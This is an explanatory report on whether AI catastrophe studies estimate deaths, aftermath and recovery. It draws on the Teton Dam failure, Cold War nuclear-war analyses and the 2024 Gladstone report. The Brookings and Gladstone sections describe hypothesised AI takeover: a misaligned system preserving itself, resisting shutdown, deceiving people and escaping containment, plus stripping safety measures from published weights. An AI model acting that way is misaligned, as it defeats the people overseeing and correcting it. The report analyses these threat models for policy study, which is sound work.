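# Do Security Studies of AI Catastrophe Model Casualties, Aftermath and Recovery?

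## Two kinds of analysis: how a catastrophe happens and what follows it

Since late 2022, government contractors, think tanks and university researchers have published studies of whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a very large number of people or brings down whole economies. Security analysts did similar work on nuclear war during the Cold War, estimating how many people it would kill, what it would destroy and how long survivors would need to rebuild. The AI studies are newer and more varied, and it is an open question how many of them examine what happens after the first day of a catastrophe.

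Answering this report's question requires distinguishing two kinds of analysis. *Mechanism analysis* is the study of the actors, capabilities, failures and steps that could lead to a catastrophe. *Consequence analysis* is the study of what follows, from deaths and destruction to the aftermath and recovery. A *likelihood estimate* is separate from both and gives a probability, or a range of probabilities, that the catastrophe occurs by a given date.

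Risk analysts have long treated these as parts of one job. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where each s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it does. The damage can have several dimensions, with lives on one axis and property on another. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage, because it makes very different dangers look alike. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and one certain death both come out at one expected death, and nobody would prepare for them in the same way.

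In practice, the word "risk" is often used more narrowly. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that it can mean only the probability that a system fails in a given period. A document titled "risk assessment" might therefore include no estimate of damage.

### A dam failure, taken apart

The Teton Dam in southeastern Idaho broke on 5 June 1976, while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Mechanism analysis examines why it broke. According to the case study *Teton Dam (Idaho, 1976)*, the dam stood on highly permeable ground that its designers had not properly accounted for and its builders had sealed badly. Water under pressure most probably fractured the fill in a trench meant to block seepage, the leak eroded the dam from within, and the watertight core cracked. The low-level outlet was still unfinished, so the operators could not lower the reservoir.

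How often dams fail is a separate question, studied with different data. In *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023) divided the number of recorded failures by the combined years of service of all American dams and got 0.00048 failures per dam-year, or about one failure for every 2,000 years of service. The rate was nearly four times as high for dams in their first five years. They describe these figures as rough, order-of-magnitude approximations, even with more than five million dam-years of data. Records of failures also differ. *Dam Failures in the U.S.*, from the National Performance of Dams Program (NPDP) at Stanford University, lists 1,645 failures between 1848 and 2017, some 900 fewer than the raw count Dupuis and colleagues started from. Dupuis and colleagues also gave every failure equal weight, whether it killed hundreds of people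 or nobody, so their rates don't measure loss of life.

Accounts of what followed the Teton Dam's collapse cover casualties, damage and recovery. A table in the Department of Homeland Security's *Estimating Loss of Life for Dam Failure Scenarios* (2011) lists 25,000 people in the path of the flood, with 1.2 hours of warning. Eleven died, six by drowning and five from stress or gunshots. The flood destroyed 733 homes and 250 businesses, according to the Idaho Office of Emergency Management's *1976 Teton Dam Collapse*, and estimates of the total damage run as high as $2 billion. A local college housed survivors in its dormitories and served more than 386,000 meals. Congress passed a $200 million relief bill, the federal government housed people rent-free for a year, and most of the towns had rebuilt within that year, according to the Museum of Rexburg's *History of the Teton Dam Flood*. Nobody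 has rebuilt the dam, and in BYU-Idaho's *50 years of memories*, the mayor of Rexburg expects a replacement to take at least 10 to 20 years.

The death toll could not have been worked out from the leak alone, because it also depended on whether people were warned. In 1972 the coal-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, released 404 acre-feet of water, compared with 250,000 at Teton, and killed 125 of the roughly 4,000 people at risk, who had no warning. At Teton, in Idaho, sheriffs' officers telephoned people they knew were in the water's path and drove from house to house. The recovery also depended on things that had little to do with the leak, including a well-organized church and about 40,000 volunteers.

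### Six questions for any study

Six questions, put to a study of any catastrophe, show how far its authors took it.

1. **What starts the event?** An answer describes a *pathway*, one particular sequence of steps from today's conditions to the catastrophe. Two sorts of pathway recur in writing on AI. In *weaponization*, people deliberately use an AI system to cause large-scale harm. In *loss of control*, people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.
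2. **How likely is it?** This calls for a probability with a date attached.
3. **How many people die?** A number will do, or a range, or a method that would produce one. A remark that millions could die indicates a scale and estimates nothing.
4. **What is destroyed?** Buildings, power stations and farmland count here, and so do institutions.
5. **How do survivors live in the first years?** This is the *aftermath*, the months and first years after the event, when food, health care, order and government are at issue.
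6. **How long does recovery take, and what would preparation change?** *Recovery* is the return of population, output and institutions to a stated level, with the time it takes. The level matters. Measured by its houses, the Teton valley recovered in about a year; measured by its irrigation dam, it still has not.

Mechanism analysis covers what starts a catastrophe, a likelihood estimate gives its probability, and consequence analysis covers everything from the death toll onward. The same questions apply to a *tabletop exercise*, a discussion in which participants play officials responding to a crisis that unfolds in set stages. By choosing the last stage, the organizers decide how much of the aftermath the participants discuss.

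Consequence analysis is often incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security divides consequences into four categories: public health and safety, economic, psychological, and effects on government, including its ability to keep order and deliver essential services. A full assessment should cover all four. But the department acknowledges that indirect and cascading effects are hard to understand and harder to quantify. It accepts deaths and direct economic losses as a minimum, so an analysis can meet its standard without describing how people live afterwards.

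That omission makes practical planning harder. The measures the U.S. Code lists for making individuals more resilient to a catastrophic incident include public alerts during periods of elevated threat and larger domestic supplies of basic necessities. Planners have to decide how much to store, for how many people and for how long, and they cannot work that out from the disaster's cause and probability alone.

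### Assuming the worst has happened

*Conditional analysis* assumes that an event has occurred and asks what follows, whatever its probability. The Department of Homeland Security's guide to dam failures is purely conditional. It explains how to estimate the number of deaths and explicitly leaves out the probability of the triggering event. American dam safety officials classify dams on the same principle. The *Tri Agency Risk Review* (2020) explains that a "high hazard" dam is one whose failure would probably kill at least one person. In 2018, about 17 percent of the country's roughly 91,000 dams were in that class. Because the label reflects who lives below the dam, even a well-built dam can be high hazard.

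Kaplan and Garrick formalize the idea in a footnote. If risk is a set of triplets, then hazard is a set of pairs, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, which keep the scenario and the damage but omit the probability. The damage in each scenario does not depend on how probable the scenario is, so it can be estimated without the probability. To estimate deaths in a flood, an analyst needs the depth and speed of the water, the hour of the day, the number of people in the valley and the warning they receive. These stay the same whether the dam had one chance in a hundred of breaking or one in ten thousand. Likewise, estimating how many people would die if a continent lost electricity for three months requires figures on food, fuel and medicine, but not the odds that an AI system would cause the blackout.

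A conditional analysis can set aside the probability of a catastrophe more easily than its cause. The department's methods apply to both accidents and attacks, but its list of factors that influence loss of life includes the cause and type of failure and the time it takes to detect one. The analysis has to describe the mechanism in enough detail to determine the initial damage. For AI it may need to describe more, because an AI system outside human control, unlike a flood, might keep acting while people were trying to recover. An analyst would have to state an assumption about this.

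Damage without probability is a poor guide to spending, since any sufficiently awful story could then justify any budget. The Department of Homeland Security calls consistent estimates of probability a critical step in assessing risk across its dams. For some dangers, however, good estimates may never be available. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the scholarship, gives three reasons why robust probabilities are hard to obtain in this field: some events are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some involve several dangers acting on one another. Kaplan and Garrick would still assign a number, since they treat probability as a measure of a state of knowledge and use it when data are scarce. Such a number can inform a decision, but a government that waited for experts to agree on it before asking how to feed survivors could wait a very long time.

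Another worry is that the list of possible scenarios is endless, so analysts will estimate the damage for the wrong ones. Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection to nuclear reactor studies by adding a category called "other" for every scenario nobody had thought of, and assigning it a probability. This works better for likelihood than for damage, because it is hard to see how anyone could estimate deaths without a scenario to work from.

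### Catastrophe, existential risk and extinction

Researchers writing about AI use three terms for the worst outcomes and do not always distinguish between them. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large loss of life or economic collapse. Studies set different lower bounds, and some include extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10 percent of the world's population, which today would be more than 800 million people, over 80 times the first threshold's death toll.

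*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition is broader and includes any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. The U.S. Code limits the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), writing for the research organization RAND, make the same distinction and class serious harm or setbacks to civilization on a global scale as "global catastrophic risk". The risk of a collapse that some people survived but never recovered from would thus be existential under Bostrom's definition but catastrophic under U.S. law.

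Extinction is the most demanding of the three. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit, and leave any who remained unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The death toll would then be the whole population, with no survivors whose food, shelter or government an analyst could study. A study concerned only with extinction can therefore be complete without covering aftermath or recovery.

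It can do so only if the extinction is quick. Many of the threats in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own. Combinations are more dangerous, as when a disaster cuts off power and food and cities soon become uninhabitable. Whether the survivors then dwindle or rebuild depends on how they live in the following years, which is a question about aftermath. Calling a catastrophe "irreversible" is also a claim about recovery, and needs consequence analysis to support it.

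The review also suggests that researchers have covered these risks unevenly. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports modelled death tolls for nuclear war, but for AI he reports three pathways to catastrophe and a survey of researchers' probability estimates.

### Why the period starts in late 2022

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced large language models to a mass public. The same autumn the U.S. State Department commissioned the study that became the 2024 Gladstone report. In December the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a detailed assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk within a year and every ten years after that.

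Public argument widened on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

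The statement contains an outcome and a comparison, but no pathway, no probability and nothing about disasters that people would survive. It would be unfair to expect all this from a single sentence, and its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), presents it as a way to "open up discussion". But much longer pieces have a similar scope. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes a mechanism in several steps: developers specify a task badly, a superintelligent system comes to treat its own survival as a subgoal, people try to stop it, and it probably wins the fight. The commentary also addresses likelihood, judging that such systems seem remote, but it bases this on a picture of AI progress that is now out of date. It doesn't discuss how many people would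 die in the fight or what would happen to any survivors.

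## Cold War studies of casualties, survival and recovery after nuclear war

By the late 1950s American analysts were quantifying the aftermath of nuclear war. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) covered shelters, long-lasting fallout and "economic recuperation", the usual Cold War term for recovery. RAND justified the work on the grounds that civil defense might soften the catastrophe and leave the United States a reasonable chance of surviving as a nation. It might also give the government more freedom of action in peacetime, presumably because a country that expects to survive a war can take a harder line in a crisis. Estimates of recovery therefore served strategy as well as relief planning, and some of the people making them had a policy to defend.

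### From an assumed attack to a recovery time

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) sets out the steps of the method most clearly. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, wrote it after the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked it to explain what nuclear war would do to civilians in the United States and the Soviet Union.

Analysts began by assuming an attack and made their analysis conditional on it. They fixed the number of weapons, their explosive power, their targets and whether they exploded in the air or on the ground, but did not consider how the war started. According to the overview of attack cases in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Office deliberately ignored the events leading up to each attack because nobody could predict them, and did not claim that the attacks it chose were likely.

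Analysts next estimated blast damage, which depends largely on overpressure, the amount by which the shock wave raises the air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). Cochrane and Mileti (1986), in *The Consequences of Nuclear War*, give distances for a bomb of one megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT, exploding on the ground. It levels every structure within 0.6 miles. Between 1.7 and 2.7 miles out, only the skeletons of multistory buildings remain. At 4.7 miles, where the overpressure falls to 2 psi, buildings have cracked walls and no windows. Analysts draw circles at these distances on a census map and count the people inside. The federal planning scenario that Cochrane and Mileti used assumes an attack of 6,559 megatons, which would put about 125 million Americans inside the 2-psi circles if they had no warning.

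Estimating deaths from fallout takes more guesswork. A bomb exploding on the ground throws up radioactive dust, the wind carries it, and the dose a person receives depends on their shelter. Analysts used a *protection factor*, the dose in the open divided by the dose inside. A factor of 3 lets in a third of the radiation and a factor of 25 lets in 4 percent. An appendix to *The Effects of Nuclear War* shows how much the death toll depends on this factor. In a Soviet attack on American missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases, fewer than 1 percent of Americans would die if everyone had a protection factor of at least 25, compared with 11 percent if there were no civil defense and everyone had a factor of 3. In a population of a little over 200 million, the difference is about 20 million people.

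Analysts then compared the surviving workforce with the surviving factories. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987), a review carried out at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes several such comparisons. One, by Goen and colleagues in the late 1960s, found that mismatches between surviving workers and surviving plants would leave manufacturing output about 20 percent below what the physical resources allowed.

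To assess whether survivors could be fed, analysts in the 1960s compared the federal government's grain reserves with a diet of 3,000 calories a day and calculated the cost of a year's stockpile. But grain also has to be processed and moved, and Goen and colleagues found that after an attack on cities and industry, demand for food products would exceed undamaged capacity by 40 percent. The effect of fallout on crops would depend on the season. Fallout in January might not harm them at all, while fallout just before the harvest would probably make harvesting unsafe.

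Analysts then estimated how many years recovery would take. Some based the estimate on an economic model and others on history, usually the rebuilding of Europe after the Second World War.

### Kahn's table

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at RAND, made this kind of estimate famous. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) proposed that the government start a civil defense program costing around $500 million. He took the argument to a wider audience in *How Many Can Be Saved* (Kahn, 1959), which attacked the common belief that all-out nuclear war would mean mutual annihilation. He called such a war a "limited catastrophe" whose limits might depend sharply on what a country had done beforehand. He thought that for the next ten or fifteen years, a feasible mix of military and civil defenses could come close to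 preserving a reasonable semblance of prewar society.

His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*. Under the heading "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", Kahn paired numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to recuperate:

| Dead | Economic recuperation |
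|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

Beneath the figures he put a question: "Will the survivors envy the dead?"

The table was meant to make people see that a war killing 2 million and a war killing 100 million are different events. Wohlstetter reports that Kahn thought the public could not tell them apart in the early 1950s but had learned to by the end of the decade. The distinction is useful to a government deciding whether to build shelters, because shelters would be pointless if all nuclear wars were equally final.

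The recovery times are much less certain than the table suggests. They refer to the economy, not to the population's return to its prewar size. The United States had roughly 180 million people in 1960, so the last row gives a recovery time even though only about one American in nine would be left alive. Kahn acknowledged that the estimates assumed a favorable political environment after the war and survivors who got through the first months and patched up essential services. They also assumed that someone would relieve the worst bottlenecks, that people would keep their habits of work and thrift and accept workable postwar standards for things like radiation, and that the effects left out of the study would turn out to be unimportant.

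Kahn also cited the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War. The country had lost a third of its wealth, and the Germans had occupied territory holding about 40 percent of its people and industry, yet by his account it rebuilt in six years. The comparison offers only limited encouragement, because the rest of the country kept its factories and a functioning government throughout the war, and a nuclear attack might leave neither. Hirshleifer (1965) reached a similar view from the historical record in *Economic Recovery*, another RAND paper. He expected a period of privation but saw no grounds for pessimism about ultimate recovery.

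Kahn argued that numbers communicate even intuitive notions more accurately than words do, and he said he had taken care to qualify his with "could", "may" and "about". It seems fairest to read his table as a strategist's intuition expressed in numbers. He had practical uses for the table, and *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) listed genetic damage, postwar medical problems and long-term recuperation among the risks that might cause leaders to weigh whether to go to war.

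### Four attacks and their death tolls

The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious. It gave ranges where Kahn had given single figures, and it never paired a death toll with a number of years. It examined four attacks, each in an American and a Soviet version:

| Case | Assumed attack | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One weapon, or ten small ones, on a single city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 200,000 to 2 million |
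| 2 | Ten missiles on oil refineries | 1 million to 5 million |
| 3 | A "counterforce" attack on the other side's nuclear forces | 1 million to 20 million |
| 4 | A large part of the arsenal on military and economic targets | 20 million to 160 million |

These figures are rounded. Elsewhere, the Office of Technology Assessment puts the top of the range for the single-city case at 2.5 million dead and 1.1 million injured, many of whom would die later. Hospitals could not have coped with the injured from one city, even with the rest of the country intact and able to help.

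The refinery attack shows most clearly how a particular loss would affect ordinary life. Ten Soviet missiles, each carrying several warheads, destroy 64 percent of American refining capacity and kill about 5 million people. The American attack destroys 73 percent of Soviet capacity but kills about 1 million, because Soviet refineries stood farther from housing and the American missiles carried mostly smaller warheads. When the analysts assumed instead that the warheads exploded on the ground and that Americans used the best fallout shelter within two miles of home, American deaths fell by a third. They also considered how the fuel shortage would affect each country. The United States might have to ban commuting by car, leaving suburban residents to move or walk a long way to a bus stop, and Soviet factory workers might have to work in the fields in place of idle tractors. The Office thought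 recovery was possible, though with immense economic damage and social dislocation.

A counterforce attack barely targets the economy, and most of the deaths it causes come from fallout. The section on recuperation in *The Effects of Nuclear War* therefore treats economic viability as not in question. The country could restore production and support itself, and its main task would be ending the disorganization. So an attack that killed up to 20 million people might leave a more workable economy than one would expect from the death toll. This is hard to reconcile with Kahn's practice of estimating recovery time from the number of dead.

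In the largest attack, everything depends on where people are. The government calculations that the Office collected give the following shares of the U.S. population killed in the first 30 days:

| What people do | Protection assumed | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in place, low estimates | 90 percent use available shelters | 35 to 50 percent |
| Stay in place, high estimates | Two-thirds use shelters, or nobody does | 59 to 77 percent |
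| Evacuate first, low estimates | 80 percent of people in risk areas leave, and everyone improvises good fallout protection | 10 to 26 percent |
| Evacuate first, high estimates | Only cities above 25,000 people empty, and between a third and two-thirds of those outside them find decent shelter | 32 to 43 percent |

For the Soviet Union, evacuation lowers the estimated toll from 20–40 percent to 9–14 percent. The estimates differ in the attack they assume as well as in shelter. The 77 percent figure assumes that every weapon explodes on the ground, which maximizes fallout, and the high estimates for an evacuated population assume a heavier attack than the low ones.

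Calculations show that evacuation could save tens of millions of lives, but they assume a war consisting of a single Soviet strike and a single American reply. They do not account for whether people could stay evacuated through a long crisis, or through attacks repeated every few days, even though the appendix to *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes more protracted wars as more likely. For its own cases, the Office assumed no full-scale evacuation. It also doubted that moving people to the right place would be enough, because they would still need food, water, sanitation and protection from one another until production resumed.

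### The largest attack, from the first day to recovery

The Office followed Case 4 further than any other. The Soviet Union strikes first, with most of its arsenal, at American military and economic targets. People die because they live near the targets or downwind of them. Targeting people deliberately would kill another 20 to 30 million on each side according to the executive summary, or 10 to 20 million according to a later chapter.

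If nobody evacuated, between 70 million and 160 million Americans would die within 30 days. In attacks of this kind, nonfatal injuries make up about 20 to 40 percent of all casualties. With 70 million dead, between 18 million and 47 million people would be injured, and many of them would die for lack of medical care. Millions more might starve or freeze the following winter, though the Office considered it impossible to say how many. If the immediate deaths fell in the lower part of the range, tens of millions more people might die later because the damaged economy could not support them.

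The government's planners designed the attack to damage 70 to 90 percent of the manufacturing value of the economic targets they chose, so the damage to industry was an input to the calculations rather than a result.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* begins its account of the recuperation period with the surviving people and goods. The survivors would be disproportionately rural and hardier than the average American, and they would lack some key industrial skills. Even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favorable circumstances. Goods would not run short at once, because far fewer people would be using the stocks. Medicines are the exception, since they spoil quickly and their makers are all in cities.

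The Office expected the worst problems to be organizational. People would not leave home to work if looters might come while they were out. They would also want to be paid, but barter is inefficient, and ration cards would need a stronger government than the country would probably have. Workers would need housing near the surviving factories. Remaining supplies would be hard to count, because owners who declared them might have them confiscated. The country might even break up into regions, each with its own money.

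All this feeds into what the Office called a race. The survivors have to raise production until it covers both what they consume and what wears out, and they have to do so before the leftover stocks run out. In symbols, with production P, consumption C and depreciation D, the stocks shrink each year by

C + D − P

and the economy becomes viable once P reaches C + D. If the stocks run out first, consumption has to fall to the level of production. Hungrier workers with worse tools then produce less, and consumption falls again. The Office thought this spiral would stop somewhere, but possibly only when the United States had returned to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. It declined to predict who would win the race. In the Soviet version of the case, described separately in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, production likewise falls before it rises, as fuel runs out and sickness, nursing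 and military service take people away from work.

Case 4 therefore includes no recovery time, but it estimates that radiation would cause millions of cancer deaths and cases of genetic damage over 40 years, many of them in countries that no weapon had hit. The Office thought a list of possibilities could fail to convey what living through them would be like, so it also commissioned a short work of fiction by Nan Randall, set in Charlottesville, Virginia, which escapes direct damage in the story.

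### What the economic models assumed

Other analysts did estimate recovery times, and many were surprisingly optimistic. Hill reviewed three decades of this work. Bickley, Crane and Pearsall (1967) considered an attack that killed 90 million people and destroyed 34 to 41 percent of the capital stock, and concluded that the survivors would live about as well as Americans had in the late 1950s. Dresch and Baum (1973) found that total output could return to its prewar level within a decade, even after the heavier of their simulated attacks. Kahn's table lists a recovery time of 50 years after 80 million deaths. The studies measure recovery differently, so they do not contradict one another outright, but a planner looking for a single figure would have found a wide range of estimates.

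Most of these results came from input-output models. Such a model starts from a table recording how much of each industry's product every other industry uses. If aᵢⱼ is the amount of product i needed to make one unit of product j, then the total output of industry i has to satisfy

xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + dᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ cᵢ

where dᵢ is what remains for households, government and investment, and cᵢ is the capacity that survived. The attack lowers the capacities, and a computer searches for the largest final output that still fits. An industry that holds back all the others is a bottleneck. The technique is good at finding these. Goen and colleagues, for instance, calculated that seven additional weapons would be enough to make petroleum a bottleneck, and that one would do it for printing and publishing.

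The coefficients aᵢⱼ describe a peacetime economy. Hill notes that, as a result, the models ignore the disruption of ordinary business relationships, treat everything within one industry as interchangeable, and allow no substitution between industries. National models also ignore geography, so they treat coal in one state as available in another whether or not a railway still connects them. Some of these errors make recovery look too easy and others too hard, so adding a few years to the estimated recovery time cannot correct for them.

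Block and colleagues (1977) found that even a table of 367 industries could not adequately represent aluminum production after an attack. Some inputs cost very little but had no substitute, so their price did not reflect their importance. Refractory brick, which normal operations require, was missing from the table.

A deeper weakness of economic models was the assumption that money works, courts enforce property rights, markets set prices and people have a reason to go to work. Hill found little substantive research on what would happen without these things. Others had complained about the gap for decades. In 1955 Cavers judged that only one of the 263 recommendations in Project East River, a large early study of civil defense, dealt with legal and economic organization. Later modelers tried to include management, finance and psychology. Peterson and colleagues (1980) found a threshold of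 damage beyond which people's psychological response prevented recovery altogether. But Cochrane and Mileti object that the equations in such models are based on past experience, under laws, prices and health conditions that would not survive a nuclear war.

Evidence from real disasters is of limited use for predicting recovery from nuclear war. The studies of earthquakes and floods that Hill reviewed generally found no long-term effect on the regional economy, and often a short boom from rebuilding. But in one simulation of an earthquake at Charleston, South Carolina, the region's prospects depended mostly on growth in the rest of the country, and after a general nuclear attack the rest of the country might be damaged too.

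Hill concluded that the literature had documented the possible destruction, identified many obstacles to recovery and described in general terms the conditions under which recovery was likely, but had produced no definitive quantitative statement on recovery itself. Even if institutions did not hold the economy back, Hill considered the quantitative work "merely suggestive" of the potential for recovery. Some researchers were also more pessimistic about the economics. The Stanford Research Institute estimated in 1970 that 500 one-megaton weapons and 200 to 300 smaller ones could prevent recovery. Cochrane (1984) assumed that industries and consumers could adapt to shortages, which should have made recovery easier, but still found conditions under which the economy never regained its prewar position.

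The medical figures don't depend on an elaborate model and are in some ways more persuasive. Cochrane and Mileti cite a calculation by Abrams that an unexpected attack of 6,559 megatons would leave 93 million survivors, 32 million of them in need of medical care. About 48,000 physicians would remain, where 1.3 million would be needed.

### What nobody could calculate

The Office of Technology Assessment's first finding was that the effects of nuclear war no one can calculate are at least as important as those analysts try to calculate. Even the death tolls rested on awkward assumptions. The American figures generally used the 1970 census, which records where people live, but on a working day many would be in factories and offices closer to the targets. Other effects were certain, but the Office could not estimate their size. These included fires, disease, the shortage of medical care and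 the way one kind of damage makes another worse. At Hiroshima, for example, the blast destroyed the fire stations and the fires then burned out of control. The Office could estimate neither the likelihood nor the size of other possible effects, such as a long economic decline, the breakup of the country, major epidemics and irreversible ecological change.

To simplify the analysis, the Office also assumed that the war ended with the attack. It admitted that a few more weapons, arriving just as survivors were rebuilding an economy, could destroy the new centers of population and government. An AI system that keeps acting while people try to recover poses a similar difficulty, as discussed earlier.

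The Office went further than the executive-branch studies it drew on, which covered only direct effects. The appendix to *The Effects of Nuclear War* states that the complex issues of national recovery had "as yet not even been properly formulated for analysis". This was in 1979, nineteen years after Kahn published his table and after a long series of recovery models. By then, according to the foreword to *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, four official bodies had independently returned to the subject after a lapse of several years. Yet a Cato Institute paper still complained that discussion of strategy focused on numbers of warheads and megatons, and that policymakers did not adequately evaluate what a war would do to an industrial society.

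The largest omission was fire. Military planners counted blast damage but not the additional damage from fires, because fires depend on the weather and on details of building construction. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that smoke from nuclear explosions could block sunlight and cool the earth's surface, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. Harvests could then fail in countries far from any explosion. In 1979 the Office had cited a 1975 study by the National Academy of Sciences and said that nobody could rule out serious ecological damage, but none of its four cases included such cooling. Burning cities and oil refineries are the main sources of smoke in the hypothesis, so even the supposedly limited attack in Case 2 might have had effects not counted in its death toll.

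Scientists still dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be. A food crisis among the survivors is less controversial, because blast and fallout would disrupt supplies even without any change in the climate. Recovery researchers were slow to study nuclear winter. Hill, writing four years after the *Science* paper, excluded meteorological effects from his review and thought it likely that many economies abroad would escape direct damage. But if the cooling were severe, the countries that escaped the bombs would be short of food themselves and unable to send any, and Kahn's assumption that the neglected effects were unimportant would be wrong. Studies of this kind still cover nuclear war, and RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk considers it alongside AI.

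## The Gladstone report for the State Department (2024)

In October 2022 the U.S. State Department invited bids for a study of the dangers of advanced AI. The request came from its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and had to decide whether AI belonged among the risks it monitors. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract in November.

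*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is the resulting "action plan", dated 26 February 2024. Edouard Harris, his brother Jeremie and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, spent thirteen months on it. They consulted more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations and "frontier labs", companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that build the most advanced AI systems. On the first page they take responsibility for the contents and say that their views are not those of the State Department or the U.S. government.

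The executive summary is 13 pages long. TIME, which obtained the full report before publication, reported that it was 247 pages long. In his section-by-section review, *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, puts the full report at 284 pages, or 161 without the acknowledgements and references.

The terms of the commission partly explain what Harris and colleagues studied. A description reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* calls the work an assessment of "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI". Nonproliferation officials mostly want to know how a dangerous technology spreads and how to stop it, and Harris and colleagues answered those questions at length. By contrast, the senators who requested *The Effects of Nuclear War* in the 1970s had asked what a war would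 do to civilians.

### How the catastrophe would start

The authors concentrate on weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization means using an AI system to design or carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or to direct swarms of robots. The attacker might steal the system. Competing labs prioritize investment in capabilities over security, and a foreign state could steal a model and use it against the United States. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, technical staff at many labs privately thought their defenses were too weak to stop a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. The authors thought such thefts were likely to succeed unless the government directly helped the labs, if they had not succeeded already.

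An attacker might not need to steal a model, because some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model, cheaply remove its safety measures or retrain it for an attack, and the developer cannot recall it. Edouard Harris told TIME that at that point "all you can do is just take the damage."

In the Gladstone report, loss of control begins with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. Developers train such a system but fail to give it the goals they intended. Because the system is very good at finding effective strategies, and power is useful for almost any goal, it may try to prevent people from switching it off, deceive them and take control of its surroundings. In the worst case, it escapes all human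 efforts to contain it. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* quotes the report's central claim, that a misaligned AGI is dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer".

Mowshowitz accepts this account but finds it too narrow because it covers only failures of alignment, the effort to make a system pursue its developers' intentions. He thinks people could also lose control through their own free choices. Competition might push companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, and some users would deliberately set a system to seek money or power for them. A government that had solved alignment would still face this danger, so the omission matters even for a study concerned only with prevention.

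### The 4 to 20 percent estimates

Harris and colleagues call the timescale and degree of risk "highly uncertain" in their summary and give no probability there. The full document has one set of estimates, which Egan reported for CNN in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Harris and colleagues asked experts at frontier labs for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, and Harris and colleagues described them as informal and probably subject to significant bias.

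The company also polled only "a handful" of researchers, in December 2023, according to Edouard Harris in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes. Harris words the question differently from Egan's story. In his version, it is about the chance of ending up, during 2024, "on a path to" a catastrophic outcome. A researcher who believed that the world might start on such a path in 2024 and reach the catastrophe ten years later would give a much higher answer to Harris's version than to Egan's.

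Neither wording specifies how bad the outcome has to be. To interpret the range, Mowshowitz used a threshold of more than 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, which he attributes to Anthropic. By that standard he put himself near the bottom of the range, but he would have called the same numbers "crazy high" for extinction. He also pointed out that an election can have global and irreversible effects. No recognized AI catastrophe occurred in 2024, but this hardly tests the estimates, which all gave that result at least an 80 percent chance.

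### The charge of hype

In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". According to the headline, he called the plan a good one.

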